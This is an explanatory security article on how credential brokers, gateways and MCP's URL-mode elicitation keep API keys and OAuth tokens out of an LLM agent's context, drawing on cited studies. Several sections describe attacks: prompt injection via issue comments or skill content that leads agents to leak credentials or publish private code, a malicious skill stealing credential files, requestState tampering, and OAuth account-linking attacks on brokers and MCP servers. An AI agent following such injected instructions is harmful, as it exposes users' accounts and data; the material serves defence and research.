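# Credential brokers and gateways that keep secrets out of a language model's context window

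## How secrets reach a language model, and what a broker changes

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. For example, it might read a file, send a request, read the reply and choose the next step. An ordinary program, called the harness, runs the loop by passing text to the model and carrying out the tool calls it returns. Most useful tasks involve an account on another service, so some requests must include a password, an API key or a token. Each of these is a secret, a value that gives access to anyone who presents it.

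A language model's context window is all the text the model can read at one step, including instructions, messages, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The window has no protected area for secrets, so a secret anywhere in it can turn up in an answer, a log or generated code, and an outsider who gets the right sentence into the window may be able to make the model reveal it. Engineers have responded with two kinds of intermediary. A credential broker holds secrets and either authenticates requests for an agent or issues it short-lived credentials. A gateway is a service that receives an agent's requests and the replies, and can check, change or block them before passing them on. One product can do both jobs.

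### One token in three places

Suppose a developer asks an agent to open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some program must send GitHub a web request containing the title and text of the issue, plus a header line that begins "Authorization: Bearer" and ends with a token. The simplest choice is a personal access token, a string that the developer generates in GitHub's settings and that stands in for a password. (The word "token" also names the fragments of text that language models process, which is an unrelated sense.)

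The part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that covers bearer tokens (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines one as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder, without a cryptographic key to prove who they are. Where the token is kept matters a good deal, because GitHub cannot distinguish the developer's agent from a thief who has the same token.

A developer can paste a secret into the chat, and the harness then sends it to the model with the rest of the conversation at each step. Programmers often expose secrets to the model in code without noticing. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post from a company that sells login software, gives the example of a tool for sending phone notifications. The tool's developer makes the service's key a required parameter, then writes the real key into the model's standing instructions so that the model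 can fill the parameter in. This keeps the key in the context for the whole session. Deleting the parameter fixes the problem. The model supplies the recipient and the message, and the function that sends the notification fetches the key when it runs.

The token can also go into a tool's configuration. GitHub offers its functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to call tools offered by other programs, called MCP servers. Under GitHub's setup instructions for the Visual Studio editor, the user puts the personal access token in an "Authorization" header in a configuration file named mcp.json. The editor sends that header itself, so the model doesn't need to read it. But the token is now in a text file, which an agent with permission to read files could open and a careless upload could publish. A sample configuration that GitHub supplies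 with the server has a placeholder instead of the token, which keeps the token out of the file.

The third place is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Auth0 recommends this for development, and it keeps the token out of the prompt. But any code the agent runs can still read the variable. If that code prints it, the harness will normally return the printed text to the model as a tool result, which puts the token in the context.

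For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from one online marketplace. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. After a first screening, they ran 3,156 of the skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the full sample. The most common cause was debugging output that programmers had forgotten to remove, which was the main source of exposure in 352 skills. One skill for Google's office software printed both of the login tokens it had just obtained. The 3.1% figure covers only one marketplace and may be an underestimate, because the code analysis followed values only within single functions and only in Python and JavaScript.

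### How many secrets are lying in configuration files

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the best current figure for secrets in tool configurations. GitGuardian sells secret-detection software and scans public uploads to GitHub. In 2025 it found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files there, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it tried them. Common types included keys for Google, Perplexity and Brave's search service, and connection strings containing database passwords. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, many of which show a key written directly into the file or the command line.

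GitGuardian recognises keys from known providers by their prefixes, patterns and checksums, and uses machine learning to classify "generic" secrets such as passwords and home-made tokens, which have no fixed form. It also filters out strings that look harmless in context, and accepts that this will sometimes discard a real secret. For the detectors most prone to false alarms, it counts a secret only if the string was valid when it first appeared. Many types of secret have no validity check, so the 8.8% is a minimum for the share that worked, and some of the other 91.2% may have worked too.

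GitGuardian's count of secrets in public MCP configuration files is a minimum, because it leaves out private repositories, laptops and chat histories. Secrets are probably more common in those places. GitGuardian found hardcoded secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It doesn't report how many MCP configuration files it examined, so the count can't be converted to a rate. The count also doesn't show how many secrets reached a model, since a key in a public file is exposed to people who browse GitHub whether or not a model ever reads it.

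### Five stages from paste to misuse

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the life of an exposed secret into five stages. They work for Corvic and also tested the company's vault for agent credentials, but the scheme is useful without the product.

The developer introduces the GitHub token by pasting it into the chat or writing it into a prompt template, a notebook or a tool definition. The token then propagates without any attacker. The conversation history keeps a copy, and copies may also end up in the execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code it writes and the error messages that code throws. These copies remain even if the developer deletes the original message.

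A leak then needs a cause, which Kenney and colleagues call the trigger. It may be a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, a malicious reply from a tool, or a mistake by the model. Chen and colleagues tested hostile triggers by planting instructions in content that each skill would process, telling the model to reveal the key. With these instructions in place, 237 skills leaked the fake credential at least once in three runs, though the same skills leaked it at most once in three ordinary runs.

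At the execution stage, someone uses the token, and GitHub allows any action the token permits. A developer in a hurry may have created a token that can read private code and delete files when the task only involved a bug report. The last stage is persistence. A long-lived bearer token keeps working from any machine, outside the agent and the company's controls, until it expires or someone revokes it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked.

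If the token never enters the context, or anything else that the agent's code can read, introduction and propagation disappear. Kenney and colleagues call them "eliminable by construction", which seems right, since a log cannot retain a string that never reached it. The trigger remains in a different form, because a hostile instruction can no longer extract the token but can still cause the model to call the issue tool. Execution does not change, because GitHub will act on any valid request the broker authenticates. Persistence is reduced but not eliminated. The token is harder to steal through the agent, but if it lasts for years in the broker, anyone who breaks into the broker has it for years.

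Kenney and colleagues also score the threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, for prompt injection through outside content from 25 to 12, and for an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. The vendor's own staff assigned these ratings on an ordinal scale, so the exact values deserve little weight, but their ordering is hard to dispute.

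### Why the trigger does not go away

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the GitHub task, it could be a comment on an existing issue, with instructions for any agent that reads it to copy the contents of a private file into a new issue. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep instructions strictly separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it receives the developer's request and the stranger's comment as the same kind of input. Training and filtering make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out.

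The resulting problem has an older name, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can trick into misusing it. Here, the agent is allowed to open issues and read private files, and a commenter who isn't allowed to do so gets the agent to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary code that no wording can override. The post also endorses a rule of thumb that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

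None of this depends on the token being visible. A broker that authenticates every request the agent makes will authenticate the injected ones too.

### What the token allows, and for how long

The damage at the execution and persistence stages depends on the kind of token. Most of the terms for describing tokens come from OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on an account without handing over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. In the GitHub task, the developer is the resource owner and the agent's application is the client. GitHub's login service is the authorization server, which issues tokens, and its programming interface is the resource server, which accepts them and holds the data. The language model has no role in the protocol, and nothing in OAuth requires the client to show it a token.

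The client receives an access token, which it sends with each request, including the one that opens the issue. In Jones and Hardt's sample reply, the access token expires after 3,600 seconds, so a thief who found it in a log the next day could not use it. The client may also receive a refresh token, which is a more serious loss if stolen because it lasts longer and can be used to obtain new access tokens. That is its only use, so the client sends it to the authorization server and never to the resource server.

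A token's scope is the list of actions it permits. For the GitHub task, the scope would ideally cover only writing issues. But the authorization server defines which scopes exist, so neither a client nor a broker can request a narrower scope than the service offers.

A token's audience is the one service that should accept it. If the agent sends its GitHub token to another company's server by mistake, that server should refuse it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting every access token this way and requires the resource server to check the audience on each request. This check doesn't stop a thief from using the token at GitHub itself. For that, the paper recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a private key held by the client, so a copied token is useless on its own.

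GitHub (2025) added OAuth login to its MCP server in September 2025, and describes it as more secure than personal access tokens because the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically. This is GitHub's account of its own design, but the change is plainly an improvement at the persistence stage, whatever its effect at the other stages.

### Out of the context, out of the sandbox, out of the harness

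People who promise to keep secrets away from the model can mean quite different things, and treating these as the same causes a lot of confusion.

The weakest guarantee is that the secret stays out of the context. Auth0's repaired notification tool meets it by having a function read the key from an environment variable, so the model sees only the result. Auth0 also argues that secrets can safely sit on the same machine as the agent, or even in the same process, provided they never enter the context window. This is reasonable for an agent with a few fixed tools, but not for one that writes and runs its own code, unless that code runs somewhere else.

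A secret kept out of the model's context can still be inside the sandbox, an isolated environment for code written by the model, as a variable or file that the code can read. Many skill frameworks have no such isolation and run scripts directly on the user's machine, with all of the user's access. Chen and colleagues found a skill that advertised weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker's web address. The theft did not require the model to see the secret, so a filter on the model's input and output would not have caught it. If the secret is kept outside the sandbox as well, hostile code cannot read it there.

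When the editor in the GitHub example attaches the header from mcp.json, the harness holds the token. A sandbox can keep the model's code from reading the token, but a bug in the harness, a compromised plug-in or an overly detailed log can still expose it. To keep a secret out of the harness, another service has to hold it and allow the harness only to request its use.

A broker can be that service, but how much it protects depends on its design. In the design that Kenney and colleagues describe, the agent's code names a connector, a record that ties a stored secret to one web address. The code sends its request to GitHub without a token, and the vault adds the header where the code can't read it. Other brokers give the agent a credential, which can still be stolen, though it may expire in minutes and open only one repository. Both kinds are called credential brokers, so a buyer told only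 that "the model never sees the secret" can't tell which kind is being offered.

A gateway on the same route could refuse every request except those that create issues in the one project, or remove private fields from replies before the model reads them. These rules matter most against attacks that don't need to steal the token. If an attacker plants a comment that gets the agent to paste private code into a public issue, the broker still adds the correct header, GitHub accepts the request, and the code becomes public. Private data has leaked through GitHub's MCP server in much this way, without a stolen token.

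## The Model Context Protocol: completing OAuth in the user's browser

Before a broker can get a token for a user's account, the user has to grant it access. MCP's URL mode elicitation lets the user do this without typing a key into the chat. The user logs in on a web page in a browser, where neither the model nor the program that runs it can access what the user enters.

Suppose the developer in the GitHub example also uses a crash-reporting service, which runs an MCP server with a tool that turns a crash report into a GitHub issue. To create the issue in the developer's repository, the service needs the developer's permission at GitHub. But its server exchanges messages only with the MCP client, the AI application on the developer's side that contains the harness.

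Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed the procedure in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* in July 2025. MCP then had rules for a client logging in to an MCP server, but none for a server that needed access to another service. They argued that without a standard method, server developers would resort to insecure ones, such as asking for API keys in ordinary forms. They rejected letting the client carry out the GitHub login because it would then have to pass the GitHub token to the MCP server, which MCP's security rules forbid. They also rejected a feature limited to OAuth, because a web address works equally well for a page where the user enters an API key or makes a payment. MCP added URL mode in its version of 25 November 2025 and changed how it works in the current version, dated 28 July 2026.

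### Why a form won't do

In MCP, "elicitation" is a server's request for information from the user partway through a task. In form mode, the older kind, the server sends a description of the fields it needs, the client displays a form, and the user's answers go back to the server through the client. The fields can hold only simple values, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* page gives a GitHub username as an example.

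Servers must use URL mode, not a form, to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, says that form answers pass through both the client and the model's context. The specification says only that they pass through the client, and a careful client could keep them away from the model. The ban makes sense either way, since a client may log whatever it handles. But it binds only the server, and a dishonest server can ignore it. The client must show which server is asking and let the user decline, so the last defence is the user noticing that a form asks for credentials.

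### Two logins and two tokens

The crash-report task involves two separate OAuth logins, and the MCP server has a different role in each.

In the first, the developer lets the AI application use the MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page defines the application as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server. When the application sends a request without a token, the server rejects it and points the application to the authorization server. The application then opens a browser, where the developer logs in. The application receives an access token for that MCP server and must attach it to every later request.

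In the second login, the MCP server is the OAuth client and GitHub is the resource server. URL mode is only for this login, and a server must not use it to log users in to itself. The application's own token doesn't change. The MCP server stores the GitHub tokens and must never send them to the application.

The GitHub token therefore stays out of the harness, but the harness still holds the token for the MCP server. A thief who copied the MCP token could call the crash-reporting tool until the token expired, and the server would use the developer's GitHub access to carry out the calls. This would do less harm than the theft of the GitHub token, because the thief could do only what the server's tools allow.

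Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The specification advises these local servers to take their credentials from the environment instead of following its OAuth procedure. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user supplies a key with an "--env" option when adding the server. Claude Code saves the entry in a configuration file and puts the key in the server's environment at startup. URL mode changes little for these servers, whose keys can leak in the same ways as any others in environment variables and configuration files.

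### From the tool call to the finished issue

The model first requests the tool, with the crash report number and repository name as arguments. The client sends the call and its own token to the MCP server. The server checks that token, looks for a GitHub token belonging to this developer and finds none.

Under the July 2026 version, a server cannot send requests to the client, so it ends the call with an interim answer, which the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* page calls an "input required" result. Here the result contains a URL elicitation request, which has a web address and a message explaining to the developer why the server needs the login. It also contains requestState, a string in which the server can record what it was doing and for whom. The client must return this string unchanged and must not try to read it. Because the original call has ended, the server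 doesn't have to keep a connection open while the developer decides.

The client shows the developer the message and the full address, and asks for consent to open the address. If the developer agrees, the client opens it in a browser.

The address leads to a page on the crash-reporting company's own site. The server first has to confirm that the person using the browser is the one whose agent made the call. Otherwise, an attacker could forward the link to a victim and attach the victim's GitHub account to the attacker's session. One way to check is to compare the browser's session cookie with the identity from the first login. The page then redirects the browser to GitHub, where the developer logs in and reviews the permissions the company is requesting.

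Once the developer approves, GitHub redirects the browser to the MCP server with an authorization code in the URL. The server sends this code directly to GitHub's authorization server and receives an access token, often with a refresh token. It stores the tokens under the developer's verified identity rather than a name supplied by the client, because a client could supply any name.

Finally, the client resends the original call with the same arguments, a record of the developer's consent and the unchanged requestState. The server checks requestState, finds the stored GitHub token, creates the issue and returns a link to it. The table lists the information each party receives.

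| Step | Model | MCP client | MCP server | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool name and arguments | The call, and its own token for the MCP server | The call and the client's token | Nothing |
| "Input required" result | Nothing, unless the client adds it to the conversation | Web address, message, unread requestState | The contents of requestState | Nothing |
| Consent | Nothing | The developer's decision | Nothing yet | The web address |
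| Login at GitHub | Nothing | Nothing | The visit to its own page, but not the password | Password and list of permissions |
| Redirect to the server | Nothing | Nothing | Authorization code | Authorization code |
| Exchange of the code | Nothing | Nothing | GitHub tokens | Nothing |
| Repeated call | The finished result | Consent record, requestState, result | All of these, and the stored GitHub token | Nothing |

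The server can use the stored token for later calls without sending the developer back to GitHub. Because the developer has approved the connection rather than each issue, a prompt injection in a crash report could still lead the model to call the tool.

### What "accept" means

A client can answer an elicitation request with "accept", "decline" or "cancel". In form mode, "accept" comes with the user's answers, but in URL mode it comes with no data and means only that the user agreed to open the page.

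It can't mean more than that, because the client can't see the browser page. After agreeing, the developer might close the tab, refuse the permissions at GitHub or have to look for a forgotten password. Barbettini and Dawson pointed out that such logins can take minutes and that users abandon some of them. So when the client repeats the call, the server has to use requestState or its own records to check whether the login is complete. If it isn't, the server can send another "input required" result.

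A server that wrongly treated "accept" as proof of a GitHub login still could not access the user's account, because it would have no token to send. On a payment page, the same mistake could lead the server to deliver something the user had not paid for. A faulty or malicious client could also send "accept" without asking the user.

The specification is less clear about when the client should repeat the call. In its general diagram of URL mode, the client repeats the call right after opening the browser, and the server may hold that second call until the login is complete. In its OAuth diagram, the second call comes after the server has stored the tokens, though the client receives no signal that they are stored. The specification recommends giving users manual controls to retry or cancel, so the developer may have to return from the browser and press a button.

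### Keeping the login page away from the model

A browser login protects the password only if the client doesn't access the page. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore forbids clients to fetch the page, or any information about it, in advance. Many chat programs do this to show link previews. Here, a preview could bring text chosen by the server into the conversation before the user had agreed to anything. It could also make the client contact an address on a private network that the server couldn't reach, a risk that Barbettini and Dawson tell clients to guard against in their proposal.

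The client must show the full address and get explicit consent before opening it. It must then use a browser view in which neither the client nor the model can inspect the page or what the user types. In the specification's iOS example, SFSafariViewController is acceptable because it keeps the page separate from the app that opened it, but WKWebView is not, because an app can run its own code inside the page and read the password as the user types it.

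Servers, in turn, must not put credentials or personal information about the user in the address. They also must not send a pre-authenticated address, which would open a protected page for anyone who has the link. Such an address would work much like a bearer token, and a malicious client could use it to impersonate the user. If servers follow these rules, the address is harmless even when it ends up in the model's context or a log.

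Under these rules, a dishonest server can still send the user to an imitation of GitHub's login page. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with look-alike characters from other alphabets. These measures work only if the user pays attention. An agent that can operate the user's browser is another risk. Anthropic's documentation lists built-in Claude Code servers named "claude-in-chrome" and "computer-use". If an agent had a tool that could read the screen or the browser tab during the login, even a correctly opened page wouldn't be private. The specification's general requirement seems to rule this out, but a client developer would have to remember to suspend such tools while the user logs in.

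### What the July 2026 version leaves to servers

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) page, the November 2025 version gave servers more support. A server could send the URL request to the client while the original call was still open, or reject the call with a special error listing the pages the user had to visit. Each request had an elicitationId, which the server could send to the client in a completion notice when the user finished. The client could then repeat the call automatically.

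The current version drops the identifier and the completion notice as part of a larger redesign. Vercel adds that servers must no longer use the special error either. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes a protocol without sessions, in which any copy of a server can answer any request and no connection has to stay open for questions to the user. A notice from server to client doesn't fit that design, so the client now repeats the call to find out whether the user has finished, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page explains. This makes large services easier to run but is somewhat less convenient for the user. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), a separate standard that includes both elicitation modes, has kept an optional completion notice.

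Servers that need to match a login with a call must now put an identifier of their own in requestState. Because this string passes through the client, the specification requires servers to treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects authorization, access to data or the server's other decisions, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check that reveals tampering, and must reject any string that fails. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that nobody can reuse the string for another user or task.

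Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example of what goes wrong without the check. A tool for deleting files asks the user to confirm, and its requestState records that the task is at step one and concerns three named files. An attacker changes the string to step two and substitutes a different file. The server then deletes that file without asking, because step two means the user has already confirmed. Encoding the string doesn't prevent this, because anyone can reverse an ordinary encoding.

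Körbächer also warns that copies of requestState may end up in logs, tool-call records or the saved conversation, even in clients that obey the rule against reading it. If anyone holding the string can resume a privileged operation, it works like a bearer token and needs the same protection. A procedure for keeping one secret out of the context can therefore put a new one there. Tying the string to the user largely solves the problem, since a thief would then also need the client's token for the MCP server. The specification only recommends this, which is odd for such an important safeguard.

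The requestState string lets a server resume a call without storing anything, but it must not contain the GitHub token, even encrypted, because of the ban on sending third-party credentials to the client. A server that uses URL mode for OAuth therefore still has to store tokens, and that store is an obvious target for attackers.

A server that performs one-time actions must also keep its own record of the strings it has accepted, because someone could use the same string twice before it expires. The server must also limit how many times it answers "input required", because the protocol doesn't. FastMCP, a toolkit for writing MCP servers in Python, sets a default limit of ten rounds, according to Vercel.

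### Which clients support it

A client declares which modes it supports, and under the July 2026 version it does so on every request. A declaration that names no mode counts as form mode only. A server must not send a URL-mode request to a client that hasn't declared URL mode, and it can't use a form to ask for a key instead.

Vercel surveyed ten clients in August 2026, using their documentation, release notes and source code. Three supported both form and URL modes: Microsoft's editor VS Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents. Claude Code documented both, but a user had reported that URL mode failed. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool supported forms and didn't document URL mode. Block's agent Goose and Vercel's own AI toolkit supported only forms. Google's Gemini command-line tool and the Claude.ai website supported neither mode. Vercel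 did not test the clients, so a "yes" in the survey is the maker's claim and doesn't show that the login page is hidden from the model.

The Model Context Protocol's official list of clients, *Example Clients*, has a single "Elicitation" label, which doesn't distinguish clients that can open a private login page from those that can only show a form.

Few clients and developer kits supported the July 2026 version at first. *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026), from Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, lists only 2 of 22 as using it, a testing tool and the official Python kit. Zuplo last verified these entries on 31 July, three days after the release, so the number is probably higher now. It may have been too low even then, since Zuplo lists the newest TypeScript kit under the November 2025 version, while the release announcement includes TypeScript among the updated kits. Anthropic's *Bringing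 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support on release day as still "being rolled out" across its products. Servers were quicker, and Zuplo reports that GitHub's MCP server supported the new version five days before its release.

Zuplo found that VS Code was among the clients using the November 2025 version, so its users would complete a URL login with the older messages. Both versions keep the password and the GitHub token away from the client, but a server may have to support both procedures for some time. The official Ruby SDK does this automatically by converting an "input required" result into an old-style request for older clients, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* page.

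A gateway between client and server must also pass on elicitation requests. According to Amazon Web Services, its AgentCore Gateway does so only if the client has declared support for them. The gateway handles the web address but not the password, which the browser sends to GitHub.

For clients without URL mode, Vercel advises server developers to send users to a secure web page of their own. In the crash-report example, the developer would connect the GitHub account on the company's website before starting the agent. This adds a step but, like URL mode, keeps the password and the GitHub token out of the model's context.

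## Attacks that link a victim's account to an attacker's agent

URL mode moves the GitHub login into a browser, so the MCP client has no access to the password or to the identity of the person logging in. If an attacker's agent requests the login and a victim completes it, a server that doesn't check whether the same user did both will store the victim's token under the attacker's name. The attacker can then use the victim's GitHub account through an agent, even though the token never entered a model's context and no model followed a malicious instruction.

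### Alice sends Bob a link

The Model Context Protocol specification illustrates the attack with two users of the same honest server, Bob and a malicious user named Alice. Suppose the server belongs to the crash-reporting service from the earlier example. Alice tells her agent to turn a crash report into a GitHub issue. The server has no GitHub token for Alice, so it sends her client a GitHub login address.

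Alice sends the address to Bob instead of opening it herself, perhaps with a note that the crash-reporting service needs reconnecting. Bob follows the link to GitHub's real login page, which asks him to grant access to a company he already uses, and he approves. The login finishes as usual, but the server stores Bob's tokens under Alice's identity because the address came from her request.

When Alice's client repeats the call, the server creates the issue with Bob's token. Alice never sees the token, but every GitHub tool the service offers now works on Bob's repositories for her. If one of the tools reads private code, she can use it to read Bob's private code.

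The usual advice about phishing doesn't help Bob much, since the page is genuine and only GitHub receives his password. The authorization server may also skip the consent page if the user has approved the same client before, according to *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft of new advice from the group that maintains OAuth. If Bob has already linked his own GitHub account to the crash-reporting service, one click could be enough for the attack to work.

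### Why the usual OAuth checks succeed

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), one of two OAuth protections that might seem relevant here, doesn't stop Alice. With PKCE, the client generates a one-time secret, sends a value computed from it with the login request, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the authorization code for tokens. Someone who steals the code can't use it without the secret. But Alice doesn't steal the code. The server both starts and finishes the login, as PKCE requires, but the wrong person is in the browser.

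The other protection is the "state" parameter, a value that the client puts in the login address and receives back with the code. OAuth's rules require the client to tie this value to the user's browser session. The rule addresses an older attack, in which the attacker inserts their own code into the victim's login so that the victim unknowingly uses the attacker's account. In Alice's attack, the attacker uses the victim's account instead.

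*Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the state check often fails here even when developers follow the rule. Some services put a session number in the link and give a matching cookie to any browser that opens it. The state then matches the cookie in Bob's browser, but both belong to a session Alice started.

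Arcade.dev, whose platform handles logins for other developers' agents, considered several more measures after the researchers privately reported the problem in April 2025. Signing the login request would prove only that it came from Alice. A short time limit wouldn't stop an attacker who was already chatting with the victim, and a limit short enough to stop that attacker would make the product unusable. The company also considered comparing account names, but some services don't return one, and a GitHub username can't easily be matched with a Gmail address. It concluded that the login had to depend on a verified user session.

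### From integration platforms to shared brokers

Related attacks predate the current wave of agents. Obsidian Security's *New OAuth Phishing Threat* describes a similar flaw that the company reported to four vendors of integration software in July 2024. One vendor, Merge.dev, confirmed a fix about five weeks later.

Luo, Wang and colleagues described the broader "cross-app" attacks in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. They studied integration platforms, such as workflow tools, voice assistants and smart-home systems, which link a user's accounts at many other companies. These platforms let outside developers publish apps, and many failed to keep one app's login separate from another's.

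A malicious app could exploit this in two ways. In Cross-app OAuth Account Takeover (COAT), the attacker gains access to the victim's account at a different, honest app. In Cross-app OAuth Request Forgery (CORF), the platform links the victim's profile to the attacker's account, so information the victim sends to the app may reach the attacker. Of 18 popular platforms, 11 were vulnerable to COAT and another 5 to CORF, including platforms from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

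Agents have since created a market for doing this work on behalf of smaller developers. An "OAuth-as-a-service" provider is a credential broker that runs OAuth logins and stores the tokens for other companies' agents. The broker's customers are called tenants, and the outside services agents can use, such as GitHub or Dropbox, are called connectors.

*Back to the Future* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described the usual design. The agent's application sends the broker an API key, a user's identifier and the name of a connector. The broker creates an empty record, called a connection, and returns its ID and a login address. After the user logs in, the broker stores the resulting token in the record. From then on, the application sends the connection ID and its API key, and the broker either hands over the token or makes the request itself.

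The connection ID is not a secret, so this arrangement can keep tokens away from the agent entirely. But OAuth's standards don't cover a client whose duties are split between an application and a broker, and each provider coordinates the two in its own way. By August 2025, the researchers had found 16 vulnerabilities in seven such services, including two run by Microsoft.

### Three ways to confuse a connection

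A connection should tie a token to one user, one tenant and one connector. The 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attack on each of these ties.

In Cross-user OAuth Session Fixation (COSF), an attacker links a victim's account to the attacker's own agent. The tenant and connector are correct, but the token belongs to the wrong user. In a demonstration against Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, researchers started a Dropbox login from the attacker's account and sent the resulting link to the victim. A victim who had authorized the connection before did not have to approve anything.

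Cross-tenant COAT makes the broker confuse one connector with another, and the researchers demonstrated this on AgentCore too. The attacker becomes a tenant and sets up a custom connector whose login address they control. When a victim starts a login for that connector, the broker records which connector the victim chose and sends the browser to the attacker's address. The attacker immediately redirects the browser to Dropbox's real login page, using the broker's own Dropbox client ID.

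Dropbox then returns a code to the broker. At the time, AgentCore used the same return address for every tenant and connector, so it could not tell from the address that the code came from Dropbox. Its record still named the attacker's connector, so it sent the code there to be exchanged. According to Würtele and colleagues, an attacker who can't exchange such a code directly can insert it into a new login of their own. The broker then exchanges the code and links the victim's account to the attacker. Even if the victim's usual agent belongs to a closed company system that the attacker can't join, the attack can still work if the company and the attacker are tenants of the same broker.

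Cross-tenant Client ID Confusion is possible when a broker registers once with GitHub and uses that registration for all its tenants, which saves each developer from registering separately. GitHub then treats all the tenants as one client. If Bob has approved an honest agent and later opens a link from a malicious one, GitHub may find the earlier approval and issue the token without asking him, even though he never agreed to let the malicious agent's developer into his account.

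### How the researchers tested vendors

To find COSF in Android apps, Luo and colleagues wrote OASIS, the OAuth Session Integrity Scanner, which examines an app's code without running it. From a large public collection, it selects apps that display the names and logos of outside services together. It then discards apps that exchange authorization codes on the phone or only open another installed app.

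For the remaining apps, OASIS looks for code that reads both the authorization code and the state when the browser returns from the login. An app that does this can check which user is logged in. If OASIS finds no such code, it classifies the app as vulnerable, on the assumption that a server elsewhere is relying only on the session in the link.

Among 27 apps where the researchers had verified account linking, OASIS correctly identified 20 as vulnerable and 4 as secure. It missed 3 vulnerable apps and raised no false alarms. In total, 23 of the 27 were vulnerable, but the apps came from a search for those with many connectors, so they aren't a random sample of Android software.

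The study found 40 vendors susceptible to COSF across apps, integration platforms and agent infrastructure. It also found cross-tenant weaknesses in eight OAuth-as-a-service providers. The researchers received $35,850 in bug bounties, so at least some vendors took the reports seriously. The results don't show what share of the market is vulnerable or whether criminals have used the attacks.

### What a survey of MCP servers found

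The connector study concerns accounts that a broker links on a user's behalf. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) mainly covers the other login, which gives an AI application access to an MCP server.

The study used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet, to collect 28,715 possible MCP servers. A program sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false match. The search engines can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, so private company systems are probably underrepresented.

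Of the 7,973 servers, 59.45% required authentication: 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key. The other 3,233, or 40.55%, let anyone use their tools. Most of the open servers that the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, which may limit the harm. But one was an internal customer database that a company had exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

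The researchers then tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. All of them supported dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar AI application register itself and receive a client ID without human approval. The researchers left out servers that needed manual registration because including them would have taken too much work. They also removed duplicates, broken servers and those with strict company access controls.

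| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---:|
| Malicious client registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts a login with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| Open redirect | The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
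| Blind client trust | The server accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | PKCE protects the login to the MCP server but not the login to the outside service | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | An attacker can change a return address hidden inside the state value | 7 |
| Code replay | An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| Weak state | The state value is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 |

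The paper reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts by type add up to 335. The difference is small and doesn't affect the ranking.

An attacker exploits the most common flaw by registering a client whose return address is the attacker's own website, then sending a victim a login link for that client. If the victim approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token to the MCP server. The attacker can then use any outside accounts the victim has linked to the server. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this flaw in a server that gives coding agents access to error reports.

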